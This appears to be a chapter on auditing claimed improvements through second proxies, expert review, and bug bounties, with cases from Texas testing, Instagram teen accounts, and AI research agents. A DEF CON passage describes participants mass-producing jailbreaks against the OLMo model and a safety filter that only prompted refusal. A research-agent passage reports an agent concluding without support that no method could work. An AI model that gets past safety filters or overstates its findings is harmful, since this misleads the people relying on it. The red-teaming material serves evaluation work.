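The guarantee covers only exact arithmetic, so it leaves out rounding and overflow. GPT-5.5's inaccurate variance kernel uses a formula that is correct in exact arithmetic, so such a proof would not expose its error. LARK also doesn't rule out writing beyond the memory set aside for the kernel, and it rejects kernels that use certain operations, including some that fast modern kernels rely on. Users must trust that its model of the GPU matches the hardware and that its Lean version of the specification is right. For nine of the ten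 production kernels, the team changed some detail of the calculation to fit the system, such as the size of an index, so their theorems apply to the adapted kernels.

LARK does not prove anything about speed, so an auditor still has to time a verified kernel against a fair baseline. A proof also cannot make up for a badly chosen task. A kernel that returns its input unchanged instead of computing ReLU would fail verification, because the proof covers negative numbers too. But if the task is to compute the softmax of a single number, a kernel that always writes 1 is equivalent to its specification, so a proof would not rule it out.

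## Auditing gains in goals that have no answer key

A proof needs an exact specification, and nobody can write one for a good education, a fair hiring decision or a teenager's well-being. A red team can still refute a claimed gain toward such a goal, because a real improvement has consequences the team can check. If pupils have become better readers, they should also do better on a reading test that their teachers did not prepare them for.

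Suppose a school district cites a rise in its pupils' average score on the state test as evidence that they have learned more mathematics under a new programme. Auditors could challenge the claim in five ways.

| Attack | What the auditors do | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| A second proxy | Give a sample of pupils a different mathematics test | The gain does not extend beyond the original test |
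| A useless policy with the same score | Work out whether holding weak pupils back a year would raise the average as much | The score can rise without any learning |
| Losses moved elsewhere | Trace pupils who missed the test and check subjects that nobody tested | Some pupils or subjects lost out, unmeasured |
| How the gain arose | Find out what teachers did differently | The programme did not cause the rise |
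| Judgement of those affected | Ask pupils and their next teachers what the pupils can now do | The people meant to benefit notice no improvement |

None of these attacks measures the true amount of learning, but any of them can show that the claim is false or too broad.

### The Texas miracle

In the 1990s, scores on Texas's state test, the TAAS, rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions afterwards and wrote very similar ones for the next year.

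Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that samples of pupils take across the country. No Texas teacher's job depended on NAEP. Trained outsiders to the classroom gave the test, and each pupil answered only some of the questions, so it was hard to drill pupils for it. To put the two tests on one scale, the team used the effect size:

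effect size = (later average − earlier average) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the TAAS but only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the TAAS, while students of colour as a group gained 0.15 on NAEP. NAEP reading scores rose about as much nationally as they did in Texas.

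Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. NAEP gains ranged from 0.25 to 0.43 and clearly exceeded the national trend, although TAAS gains were larger. By eighth grade, Texas was again close to the national trend. White pupils' average NAEP mathematics score rose 56 points between fourth grade and eighth grade four years later, compared with 54 points nationally. Black pupils' average rose 50 points both in Texas and nationally.

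Texas officials also credited the state with closing the gap between white and minority pupils. On NAEP, the gap between white and black fourth graders in reading was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. The gap on the TAAS started somewhat smaller and narrowed substantially, and by 1998 it was about half as wide as the NAEP gap.

These results support part of the Texas claim. Pupils did improve, and unusually fast in fourth-grade mathematics. But NAEP does not support the claim of exceptional progress in reading, and it contradicts the claim about the gap. Texas was probably not unique, since Klein and colleagues cite earlier studies that found inflated scores elsewhere, including Koretz and Barron's (1998) study of Kentucky.

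### Different content or inflated scores

Defenders of the TAAS could reply that the two tests cover different content. Texas wrote its test for its own curriculum, whereas a national panel decided what NAEP should cover. If Texas teachers taught what the state asked, their pupils would naturally improve more on the state's test. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, then ask how different reading and mathematics in Texas could be from elsewhere. That is a fair question, but they could not answer it because they did not compare the content of the two tests.

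The argument was also political, because the study appeared two weeks before a presidential election in which George W. Bush, the governor of Texas, was a candidate. *The Real Improvement in Texas Schools*, an opinion piece in The New York Times (2000), called the study flawed and misleading. An earlier team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein worked, had praised Texas's progress on NAEP itself. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* says the later paper seemed to contradict the earlier one. The two teams had asked different questions and used different data and methods. An auditor who plans to use a second proxy should therefore agree with the claimant beforehand on which test to use and how to analyse the results.

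Different content could easily explain a smaller gain on NAEP, but it less naturally explains why the gap narrowed substantially on the TAAS and widened slightly on NAEP. Part of the reason may be that the TAAS was too easy. If strong pupils already answered nearly everything correctly, their scores could not rise much, and weaker pupils would appear to catch up. The narrowing would then be partly false, but the TAAS would also have understated the strong pupils' gains.

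Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken the TAAS. Pupils who did well on TAAS mathematics tended to do well on another mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.) Correlations usually rise when researchers compare school averages, because individual luck cancels out. Correlations among the tests the team gave rose from about 0.55 to between 0.71 and 0.88. But the correlation between TAAS mathematics and the other mathematics test fell to 0.02, so a school's average on one gave almost no indication of its average on the other.

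With only 20 schools, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.46, though that would still be unusually low. The schools all came from one part of the state, and Klein and colleagues decline to generalise from them. They recommend regular "audit testing", in which outsiders check a state's results with a different test. To answer the defenders, the best audit test would cover Texas's own curriculum but use unfamiliar kinds of question. If the gain disappeared on that test, different content could not be the reason.

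### Raising an average without teaching anyone

Suppose 90 pupils in a grade would score 70 on a test and ten would score 40, for an average of 67. If the school makes the ten repeat the previous grade, the average rises to 70, although nobody has learned anything. A higher average alone therefore can't establish that pupils learned more. Similarly, a program that earns benchmark points without doing the task discredits the benchmark.

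It doesn't show that the school raised its average this way. To show that, the auditor needs to know how many pupils the school held back. Holding back only one of the ten would raise the average by about 0.3 points, which could explain only a tenth of a three-point gain.

Klein and colleagues cite evidence from Walter Haney, an education researcher at Boston College, that Texas was holding back more pupils, more were dropping out, and the state was excluding more pupils with disabilities. *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth* (Toenjes and Dworkin, 2002) disputes Haney's account of Texas. If he was right, the absence of these pupils would have raised the NAEP averages too, so even the small NAEP gains may overstate the improvement. A second test does not protect against a fault it shares with the first. Comparing all ten-year-olds, whatever their grade, would show the effect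 of holding pupils back, and tracing the absent pupils would show the effect of exclusions.

The losses may also fall on subjects outside the test, because teachers in Texas reported spending a great deal of class time on test preparation and the school day did not get longer. Some schools also hired contractors to help raise their scores. This evidence about how the gain arose is consistent with a gain that appears mostly on one test, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from coaching. Measuring that would require comparing schools that did a lot of coaching with similar schools that did little.

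### Testing Instagram's promises

In September 2024, Meta announced that it would move teenagers on Instagram to Teen Accounts, with limits on who could contact them and what they could see. No one can measure a teenager's safety exactly, but an outsider can check whether a safety feature does what the company promised. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes such a test, led by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, with researchers from New York University and Northeastern University.

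The testers created accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents, and for adults and teenagers with bad intentions. They kept the teen accounts on their default settings and tested them right after creating them and again two weeks later. The scenarios included a teenager using the app normally, a teenager trying to get around a restriction, and a stranger trying to reach a teenager. Béjar ran a first round in March 2025, and the wider team repeated the tests in June and July.

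The team tested 47 of the 53 entries on Meta's list. It rated 30 features red because they were no longer available or a tester could get round them in less than three minutes. Nine were yellow, meaning they gave some protection but had serious limitations, and eight were green, meaning fully effective. In March, for example, an adult could message a teenager who didn't follow them, and a single such message was enough to disprove Meta's claim that this was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed the fault later.

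Meta called the report misleading and speculative. According to the Associated Press' *Instagram's 'Deliberate Design Choices' Make It Unsafe for Teens Despite Meta Promises*, the company objected that the testers had graded many features on what they wanted rather than on what Meta had promised. For instance, the report criticised a tool for hiding comments because it left the work to the victim and did not ask why the comment was hurtful, which Meta had never said the tool would do.

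The objection is fair for many of the yellow ratings, since Fairplay gave yellow to features that worked as described but had to be switched on by users. It is much weaker against the red ratings, as one of Meta's own examples shows. The testers sent abusive messages that a filter called Hidden Words did not catch, and Meta replied that the filter covers only message requests. But Meta had also promised that the filter would cover comments, and the testers posted an offensive comment that stayed visible.

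The test can't show whether teenagers are safer than before, and Fairplay says it did not measure how often harm occurs. Meta replied that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both could be right, because a filter that a determined teenager can defeat in three minutes may still help the many who never try. To test Meta's claim, an auditor would need Meta's data and a comparison with similar teenagers without the protections.

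### Later results on the same features

Researchers from the same two universities then tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, from December 2025 to June 2026 according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. They asked whether each feature works as described and whether a child could realistically use it, they write in an article for the Social Science Research Council. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 51 features failed, including 20 of the 29 on Instagram. Nine were missing, 34 were broken and eight worked but were too hard to find or set up. Separating these categories helps answer Meta's earlier objection, because 43 of the failures don't depend on how easy the researchers thought a setting should be to find.

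The failure rate on Instagram was 69%, compared with 64% rated red in 2025. Because both the features and the criteria changed, the increase isn't evidence that the app got worse. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* notes that The New York Times replicated the findings. Meta again said that the researchers had misrepresented its features or given no evidence. Engadget corrected its article, which had presented a working Instagram feature as a failure.

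Adoption is another useful proxy, because a tool that hardly anyone uses can't have done much good. In August 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted in court that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing low adoption in early tests, SBS reported.

The trial ended that month in a settlement with 47 states, worth up to about $17 billion, in which Meta denied wrongdoing (*Meta reaches $16.68B settlement over social media harms to children*). An independent auditor will assess how Meta implements the required features and how effective they are, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The auditor can use test accounts to check implementation, but effectiveness depends on what happens to real teenagers.

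The settlement also requires daily time limits, but a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram may open TikTok instead. An auditor who counted only minutes on Instagram would then record a gain even if total screen time stayed the same. Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar features and pay the same amount between them.

### Asking the people affected

A drop in complaints would be very weak evidence for a claim that Instagram had become safer. Fairplay cites Meta's own estimates that fewer than 1% of users report their harmful experiences and that only 2% of those who report get help. Making the reporting button harder to find would also cut complaints without preventing any harm.

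Moderators' decisions are an unreliable substitute because moderators often lack context. More than 90% of the material users reported for bullying broke no rule, and half of the most severe cases looked harmless or even friendly to the reviewer. For example, the victim may know that an apparent compliment repeats a cruel joke from school. Fairplay therefore recommends large surveys that ask users what has happened to them, such as one Meta already runs.

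Survey results depend heavily on whom the auditor asks and how. According to Northeastern University, YouTube responded to the 2026 test by saying that 84% of parents who had used its supervision tools agreed that the tools gave them confidence in their child's safety. That figure excludes parents who never used the tools, and a parent can feel confident while the child gets around them. An auditor would do better to ask a random sample of teenagers about specific events in the past week, using the same wording before and after the change. The sample should include teenagers who have left the platform, since the worst experiences may have driven them away.

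Even honest, accurate answers seldom reveal what caused a change, so the auditor still needs a comparison group. For example, a girl may know that she received fewer unwanted messages this month, but not whether a new filter stopped them or the sender lost interest.

### Expert judgement as a last resort

Sometimes there is no good second measure and nobody to survey. If a research agent claims to produce better research ideas, their value may not become clear for years, so an auditor can do little except ask experts, whose judgement is often poor. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

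In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to get better judgements by choosing reviewers who already knew the question well. In their *shadow evaluations*, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the problem, then grade the agent's attempt.

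One test used the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model fees for each question. One author gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other gave 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents managed the engineering without help, but the graders found the experiments badly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change and, when they failed, concluded that no method could work.

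The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. The agents' logs are a less subjective check. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they read the logs. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed, and newer models may do better.

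The agents also had AI systems review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it usually gave a weak rejection, which was milder than the experts' verdicts. It raised many of the same objections as the experts but buried them among minor ones. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. A test of such a reviewer should include some good papers, such as the ones the human authors wrote.

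*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this kind of judgement in AI safety research. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI-written research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error with 92 pairs is about 5 points, so even the best model was only just distinguishable from chance. All the other models tested scored within two standard errors of 50%, so guessing could explain their results.

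The 77% figure overstates how well the experts did on ordinary cases. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score the proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of colleagues 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% over all judgements and 68% for those in which the researcher felt strongly confident, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The benchmark keeps only confident judgements in which the two scores differ by at least two points out of five.

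The experts could also agree and still be wrong, because they work in one small field and may share its fashions. Nobody has carried out the 92 pairs of proposals to see which ones produced useful results.

An auditor can therefore use experts to refute a bold claim, such as that an agent writes papers fit for a leading conference, but will struggle to refute a modest one. If experts prefer the new method's output 68% of the time, about 60 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it 53% of the time, the auditor needs about 2,200. Using an AI judge makes that many comparisons affordable, but the judge may add its own errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

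### A second proxy is still a proxy

The main objection to this approach is that the auditor only replaces one imperfect measure with another. Klein and colleagues quote the testing expert Robert Linn, who warned that disagreement between the tests does not prove that NAEP is right and the state test wrong. Anthropic likewise calls the simulated conversations it used to check its agents' safety methods "only proxies" for real-world misbehaviour.

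The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the second measure useless. Suppose that

gain on the first proxy = g + s

gain on the second proxy = c × g

where g is the real gain, s is the part of the score gain that is peculiar to the first proxy, and c is the share of a real gain that should appear on the second. This assumes that nobody has been optimising the second proxy. For white fourth graders' reading in Texas, the two gains were 0.31 and 0.13. If a real gain should appear in full on NAEP, c is 1, so the real gain was 0.13 and the other 0.18 was peculiar to the TAAS. If c is about 0.42, the whole 0.31 was real.

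In their reply about content, the defenders are therefore claiming that c is well below 1. People can investigate that by comparing the questions on the two tests, or by measuring how much NAEP scores rise when pupils learn to read better in a programme unrelated to either test. They can make progress without a perfect measure of reading.

A disagreement between two proxies refutes a claim if the claim implies that the second proxy should have moved and that proxy is sensitive enough to have shown it. The two sides should agree on both points before anyone sees the result. If Texas had agreed that at least half of any reading gain on TAAS would appear on NAEP, a TAAS gain of 0.31 would have required a NAEP gain of at least 0.155. The actual NAEP gain was 0.13, a shortfall small enough that it could be due to chance.

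If the second proxy covers something the claim can do without, disagreement narrows the claim rather than refuting it. "Pupils read better" becomes "pupils do better on the kind of reading that Texas tests", which may still be worth having. If the second proxy is too noisy or too remote from the goal to respond to a real gain, the disagreement shows nothing. For example, a drop in unwanted messages to teenagers might be far too small to affect the results of a national survey of their mental health.

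Using several proxies with different weaknesses helps because any explanation for a false gain then has to fit the results on all of them. The proxies can still share a fault, as the two Texas tests would if both left out the same pupils. A proxy also loses its value once people are rewarded for raising it, and NAEP was useful in Texas largely because nobody's pay depended on it.

### Disagreements about values

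Better evidence can settle how much of a reading gain should appear on NAEP, but not what people ought to want. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A system that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors, but it selects men at two and a half times the rate of women. A new system that selects 35 from each group equalizes the rates, but it must reject at least 15 qualified men and accept at least 15 unqualified women.

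Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the new system is fairer. One may call it fairer because men and women now have the same chance of a job, while the other may call it less fair because it treats equally qualified people differently. An auditor can refute the claim that the new system is fairer by every measure. Some disputes about fairness are about facts, so the auditor can also check whether "qualified" is itself a biased label. But if women had fewer chances to earn the qualification, whether the employer should make up for that is again a question of values.

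Meta and its critics can likewise agree that an Instagram tool lets teenagers hide hurtful comments and still disagree about whether a company should leave that job to a child. Fairplay's yellow ratings depend partly on its answer to that question, so an auditor should report separately whether the tool works and whether it meets Fairplay's preferred standard. In the hiring example, an auditor can confirm the employer's claim that its selection rates are now equal, but should also report how many qualified applicants lost a job as a result.

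## Bounties and contests for breaking a claim

A small audit team tries only the attacks its members think of, but a bounty pays anyone who finds one that works. Software companies have long bought reports of security flaws this way. Google paid outsiders more than $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. A contest works similarly but takes place at a set time. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, competitors earned $1,298,250 in three days for 47 previously unknown flaws (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). Most of the evidence on how bounties work comes from security, but researchers have also tried them on scientific papers and on a language model's documentation.

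### When a search is worth the cost

A *hunter* is someone who searches for flaws in the hope of a bounty. A hunter who cares only about money will start searching if

p × R > c

where p is the chance of winning the reward, R is its size, and c is the cost of the search, including the hunter's time. A 1-in-20 chance at $5,000 is worth $250, so it won't attract someone whose search costs $600. To attract that person, the claimant could raise the reward above $12,000. It may be cheaper to lower c by supplying the test code, the research agent's logs and free computer time.

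To win, a hunter must find a flaw, convince the judge and usually report it before anyone else. Suppose ten equally skilled hunters look for the same flaw. If each has a 50% chance of finding it, somebody almost certainly will, and each hunter's chance of being first is only about 10%. If each has a 5% chance of finding it, a rival seldom finds it first, so each hunter's chance of being first is still about 4%. A crowd therefore makes easy flaws much less rewarding to look for, but makes hard ones only slightly less rewarding.

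The claimant could instead split the reward among everyone who reports the same flaw. This makes each hunter's earnings less variable without changing the average. Paying every duplicate in full would be a mistake, because hunters could pass their findings to friends, who would also collect the full reward.

In the economic model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, the company also competes with the hunters, who earn nothing for flaws it finds itself. A claimant known for careful testing may therefore have to offer a larger bounty. In the model, a company should sometimes lower its reward as more hunters join, and it can end up worse off by discouraging duplicate reports. Those results may not carry over to claimed improvements, because the model's hunters can profit by attacking the company instead, an alternative that someone who has refuted a benchmark score rarely has.

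### What a higher reward bought Google

In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the least important ones unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, all of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Confirmed flaws rose from about 37 to about 50 a month. The team measured the response as an elasticity:

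elasticity = percentage change in flaws found ÷ percentage change in average payment

The overall elasticity was 0.21, which means that doubling the average payment would bring in about a fifth more flaws. For the most serious tier it was 7.2, but the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 2.2 and 32 because there were so few cases. Hunters found six such flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good also rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month.

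Some of the increase may have other causes. Google reworded its top category in the same month, so it may have put some flaws there that it would previously have ranked lower. In October it also launched a separate programme for its Cloud products. When Wang and colleagues left out all Cloud flaws, the total number of flaws no longer rose significantly, but the numbers of top-tier and exceptional flaws still did.

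The overall elasticity is a poor guide to setting prices, because the average payment also rises when hunters find worse flaws. In two Google programmes with unchanged price lists, the average payment rose by 76% over the same period. The count of top-tier flaws is better evidence, and it suggests that a high price for serious findings works. The study can't show the effect of paying more for minor flaws, because Google didn't do so.

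The higher reward did not noticeably increase the number of newcomers. It seems to have attracted a few very productive ones, while experienced hunters shifted to more serious flaws.

### Setting the terms

Suppose a company claims that its new kernel runs at least 1.3 times as fast as compiled PyTorch on a stated range of inputs. A bounty on that claim might have the following terms.

| Question | Possible term | What it prevents |
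|---|---|---|
| What counts as a valid break? | A script that runs on the official set-up and shows a permitted input where the speedup is below 1.3 in nine of ten runs | Arguments about whether a slow run was bad luck |
| Who judges? | An engineer whom neither side employs, named in advance | The claimant rejecting awkward reports |
| How does payment depend on severity? | $10,000 if the kernel is no faster on average, $500 for a single slow input | Hunters reporting only trivial faults |
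| What happens to duplicates? | The first complete report wins, and the judge publishes the time of each | Suspicion that the claimant favoured a friend |
| What access do hunters get? | The code, the input generator and 20 hours on the right GPU | Only people with expensive hardware taking part |
| Who may publish? | The hunter, after 30 days, whatever the verdict | The claimant buying silence |

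Security programmes often need a longer delay before publication, because criminals could use the details of a flaw before it is fixed. At Pwn2Own, companies get 90 days to fix a flaw before the organisers disclose it, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 results* (2026). Publishing a refutation of a claimed speedup carries no such risk, so the claim's owner has little excuse for keeping it quiet. A method of getting past a chatbot's safety training might justify a delay.

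### Paying for time or for findings

If a bounty pays only for findings, the claimant pays no rewards when nobody succeeds, and the hunters bear all the risk of unpaid work. Paying for time shifts that risk to the claimant. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes a mix of the two that a group of psychologists tried in 2020. They gave five critics $200 each and three weeks to attack a completed study that was ready to submit to a journal, with full access to the data, materials and code.

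Ruben Arslan, who had earlier offered bounties for errors in his own papers, was the neutral arbiter. For each new problem he accepted, the organisers donated $100 to charity if it might invalidate a conclusion, $20 if it was a minor fault in reproducing the calculations, and $10 if it was easily fixed.

The critics filed 107 reports containing 18 or 19 separate issues (Lakens and Tiokhin give both numbers). Five were major, including two unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation. The researchers put off submitting the paper and began a new study to address some of the criticisms. Fees and donations came to $1,660, or $332 per major issue. That is cheap, but nobody gave the same manuscript to ordinary peer reviewers for comparison. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that the approach is feasible. They add that the critics would have been more useful before the experiment, when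 the researchers could still have changed it.

The organisers considered making the critics co-authors but decided that this would create a conflict of interest, because a critic whose objections made the paper unpublishable would lose the reward. In interviews, the critics said they didn't think they deserved authorship, and several had no use for it in their careers. They also said the donations had hardly motivated them and they were happy to find errors for decent pay. The fixed fee therefore probably mattered more than the price per error.

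Asking for error reports without offering a reward may not work for an ordinary research paper. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan writes that an anonymous form for reporting errors in his work received only one submission before he began offering money.

### ERROR at the University of Bern

Arslan now helps run ERROR, a programme based in Bern that pays experts to look for mistakes in influential published papers, with larger payments for more serious mistakes. Authors who take part also receive a fee, and a bonus if their work proves reliable. Elson, Hussey and colleagues say in *ERЯOR* that they want to learn how common errors are and whether paying people to find them is worth the cost.

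The first review, published in May 2024, covered a paper on how experiments measure people's ability to stop an action. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford, found minor errors that did not affect the results. He had checked only a tenth of the studies in the paper's literature survey. The author, Jan Wessel, then had his trainees recheck all of them, and they found more mistakes but also made some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error somewhere without noticing.

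Elson reports in *The ERROR project* (2025) that ERROR had published four full reviews by July 2025, and that one of them found an error affecting a core conclusion. The paper with the error linked police killings in the United States to regional racial bias. ERROR (2025) recommended a correction, and the paper's authors publicly thanked the reviewer. The programme plans about 100 reviews over four years.

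Those four papers are weak evidence of how often published work is wrong. ERROR examines a paper only if its authors agree, partly because reviewers need data and code that are often not public. By October 2024, ERROR had consent for only 17 of 134 selected papers, according to The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific ERRORs* (2024). Careful authors with tidy files are probably more likely to agree than careless ones, so the sample may make the literature look better than it is.

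Readers of Elson's account asked whether an author could plant an error and split the bounty with a friend. The organisers replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers, and that few people would spoil an important paper for a few thousand Swiss francs. A funder who pays bounties on research agents' reports should be more careful, because an agent's owner could plant a flaw in minutes. The owner gains nothing from this if they pay the bounty themselves.

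### Judging 200 reports in two days

In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI challenged visitors at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, to show that its language model OLMo fell short of its documentation. The organisers had deliberately filled the documentation with claims that no model could meet. A report had to describe a problem that mattered, support it with evidence and show that it contradicted the documentation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

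Most reports failed at the first check. Participants who were used to ordinary software often submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. One working break-in is enough in security, but everyone expects a language model to fail occasionally, so one bad answer may be due to chance. The judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically on a whole class of prompts.

During the first day, the judges added a $50 prize for interesting single failures and kept $500 for systematic ones. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, the disguised harmful requests, so they submitted a large number of them for the small prize. At the end of the day, the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges refused single prompts and again when they tightened the rules. After several discussions with them, he learned to show general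 failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend keeping a small prize with a firm limit on how many a person can win.

The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the cases where the model behaved well. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments did not match their own data. To save time, the judges gave a full review only to reports that passed quicker checks. They also needed specialists, because a computer scientist can't easily tell whether a chemical formula is dangerous or whether legal advice is wrong.

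The organisers also discovered that they had set up OLMo's safety filter more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it only prompted the model to refuse and did not block the answer. Some successful attacks may therefore have depended on this mistake, and a judge would need to repeat them with the intended set-up before counting them against the filter in general.

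Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation implied OLMo could give legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave it, sometimes with invented information, and the judges changed the documentation to exclude that use. This narrowed the claim without improving the model, which is a proper outcome provided that people who read the old claim also see the correction. However, the judges included the model's own developers, who were deciding how much of their own claim to give up.

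### The flood of reports at cURL

cURL is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure* (2026). From 2019 it paid for security reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Hunters found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and earned just over $100,000, or about $1,150 for each one.

At first, more than 15% of reports described real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted plausible AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. If a report takes two hours to check, finding each real flaw takes about 13 hours at the old rate and at least 40 at the new one. People keep sending such reports because the expected reward can exceed the cost of submitting one. For example, someone who spends $2 worth of time on a report with a 1-in-50 chance of winning $500 makes an average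 profit of $8.

Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026. The project then spent a month on GitHub, which lacked features the team needed, and returned to HackerOne in March without the payments. The bad reports had almost stopped. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April about 15% to 16% of reports were genuine again, though nearly all showed signs of AI assistance. Maintainers of Linux, Firefox, git and Django described the same change in an informal poll.

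AI tools were also getting better in those months, so the end of the payments may not be the only cause of the improvement. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the problem. But Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid bounties, had seen no comparable rise in reports over the previous year, so payment alone can't explain the rise at cURL. Some paying programmes still struggle. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says that AI has made the company's old problem of invalid reports dramatically worse.

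Although the reports had improved, by May 2026 cURL was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them. In October the project planned to fix 22 vulnerabilities in one release, and nobody had offered a reward for any of them. It brought the release forward because one of the vulnerabilities was serious, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

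Bug hunters may work on cURL without pay because it is famous and AI has made flaws easy to search for. Finding a flaw in software that almost everyone uses is good publicity. An obscure claim that an agent has improved a weather model offers none, so its owner will probably have to pay people to try to break it.

### Keeping out bad reports

Before he ended the payments, Stenberg tried several milder measures, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming people publicly helped a little.

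A claimant could also require a refundable deposit, which the hunter loses if the judge rejects the report. With a $10 deposit, the careless reporter in the earlier example would lose $1.80 on average instead of making $8. Someone who is 80% sure of a finding would expect to lose only $2 of the deposit on average. Stenberg decided against charging reporters, because international payments and refunds are a burden and the charge would deter some people with real findings. A deposit also gives the claimant a reason to reject good reports, unless forfeited deposits go to somebody else.

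Reputation systems give more access to hunters whose past reports were sound. This saves the judge time but can shut out newcomers, and at Google a few newcomers produced many of the extra findings after it raised its bounties. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also compared similar HackerOne reports that had received different verdicts, and found that judges tended to favour hunters with higher reputations in borderline cases. Hiding the hunter's name until the verdict would reduce that bias.

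The claimant can go further and admit only invited hunters. Swiss Post has run both private and public programmes for its electronic voting system. It invited more than 1,500 people to the private one and received 39 reports in nine months, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme*. Two of these reports exposed serious weaknesses in the cryptography and together earned €47,500. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists 103 reports to the public programme in three months of 2025, of which the company had rejected 84 and accepted five, none about cryptography. The private programme produced the most valuable findings with far less sorting, though the comparison is rough because the programmes differed in length and the easier flaws may have been gone by 2025.

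AI systems could take over some of the judging, but Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted about 72% of the invalid reports in their test. It was given only the text, and a false report can read just as well as a true one. Newer models may do better, but for many claims the judge can avoid the problem by requiring and running a script that reproduces the failure.

This requirement costs honest hunters little, because they write the script only after finding something. If the script takes $150 worth of work and a hunter has a 1-in-20 chance of success, the expected cost is $7.50. Someone who invents a flaw can't produce a working script. The rule also excludes people who can't program, such as a teacher who notices that a tutoring system confuses her pupils. At DEF CON, participants could submit evidence through a programming interface, but most accepted reports came through a simple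 web page. A claimant who wants findings from a wider public has to provide similarly simple tools or pay someone to turn complaints into tests.

### What hunters leave alone

Bounty hunters have little incentive to look for flaws that take a long time to appear. Suppose a company claims that a new training method makes its chatbot safer, but the effect wears off after six months of further training. A hunter would have to follow the model for half a year, perhaps until after the bounty had closed, and could earn money elsewhere in the meantime. The company can keep the bounty open for longer, but few hunters will plan their work around a payment that distant.

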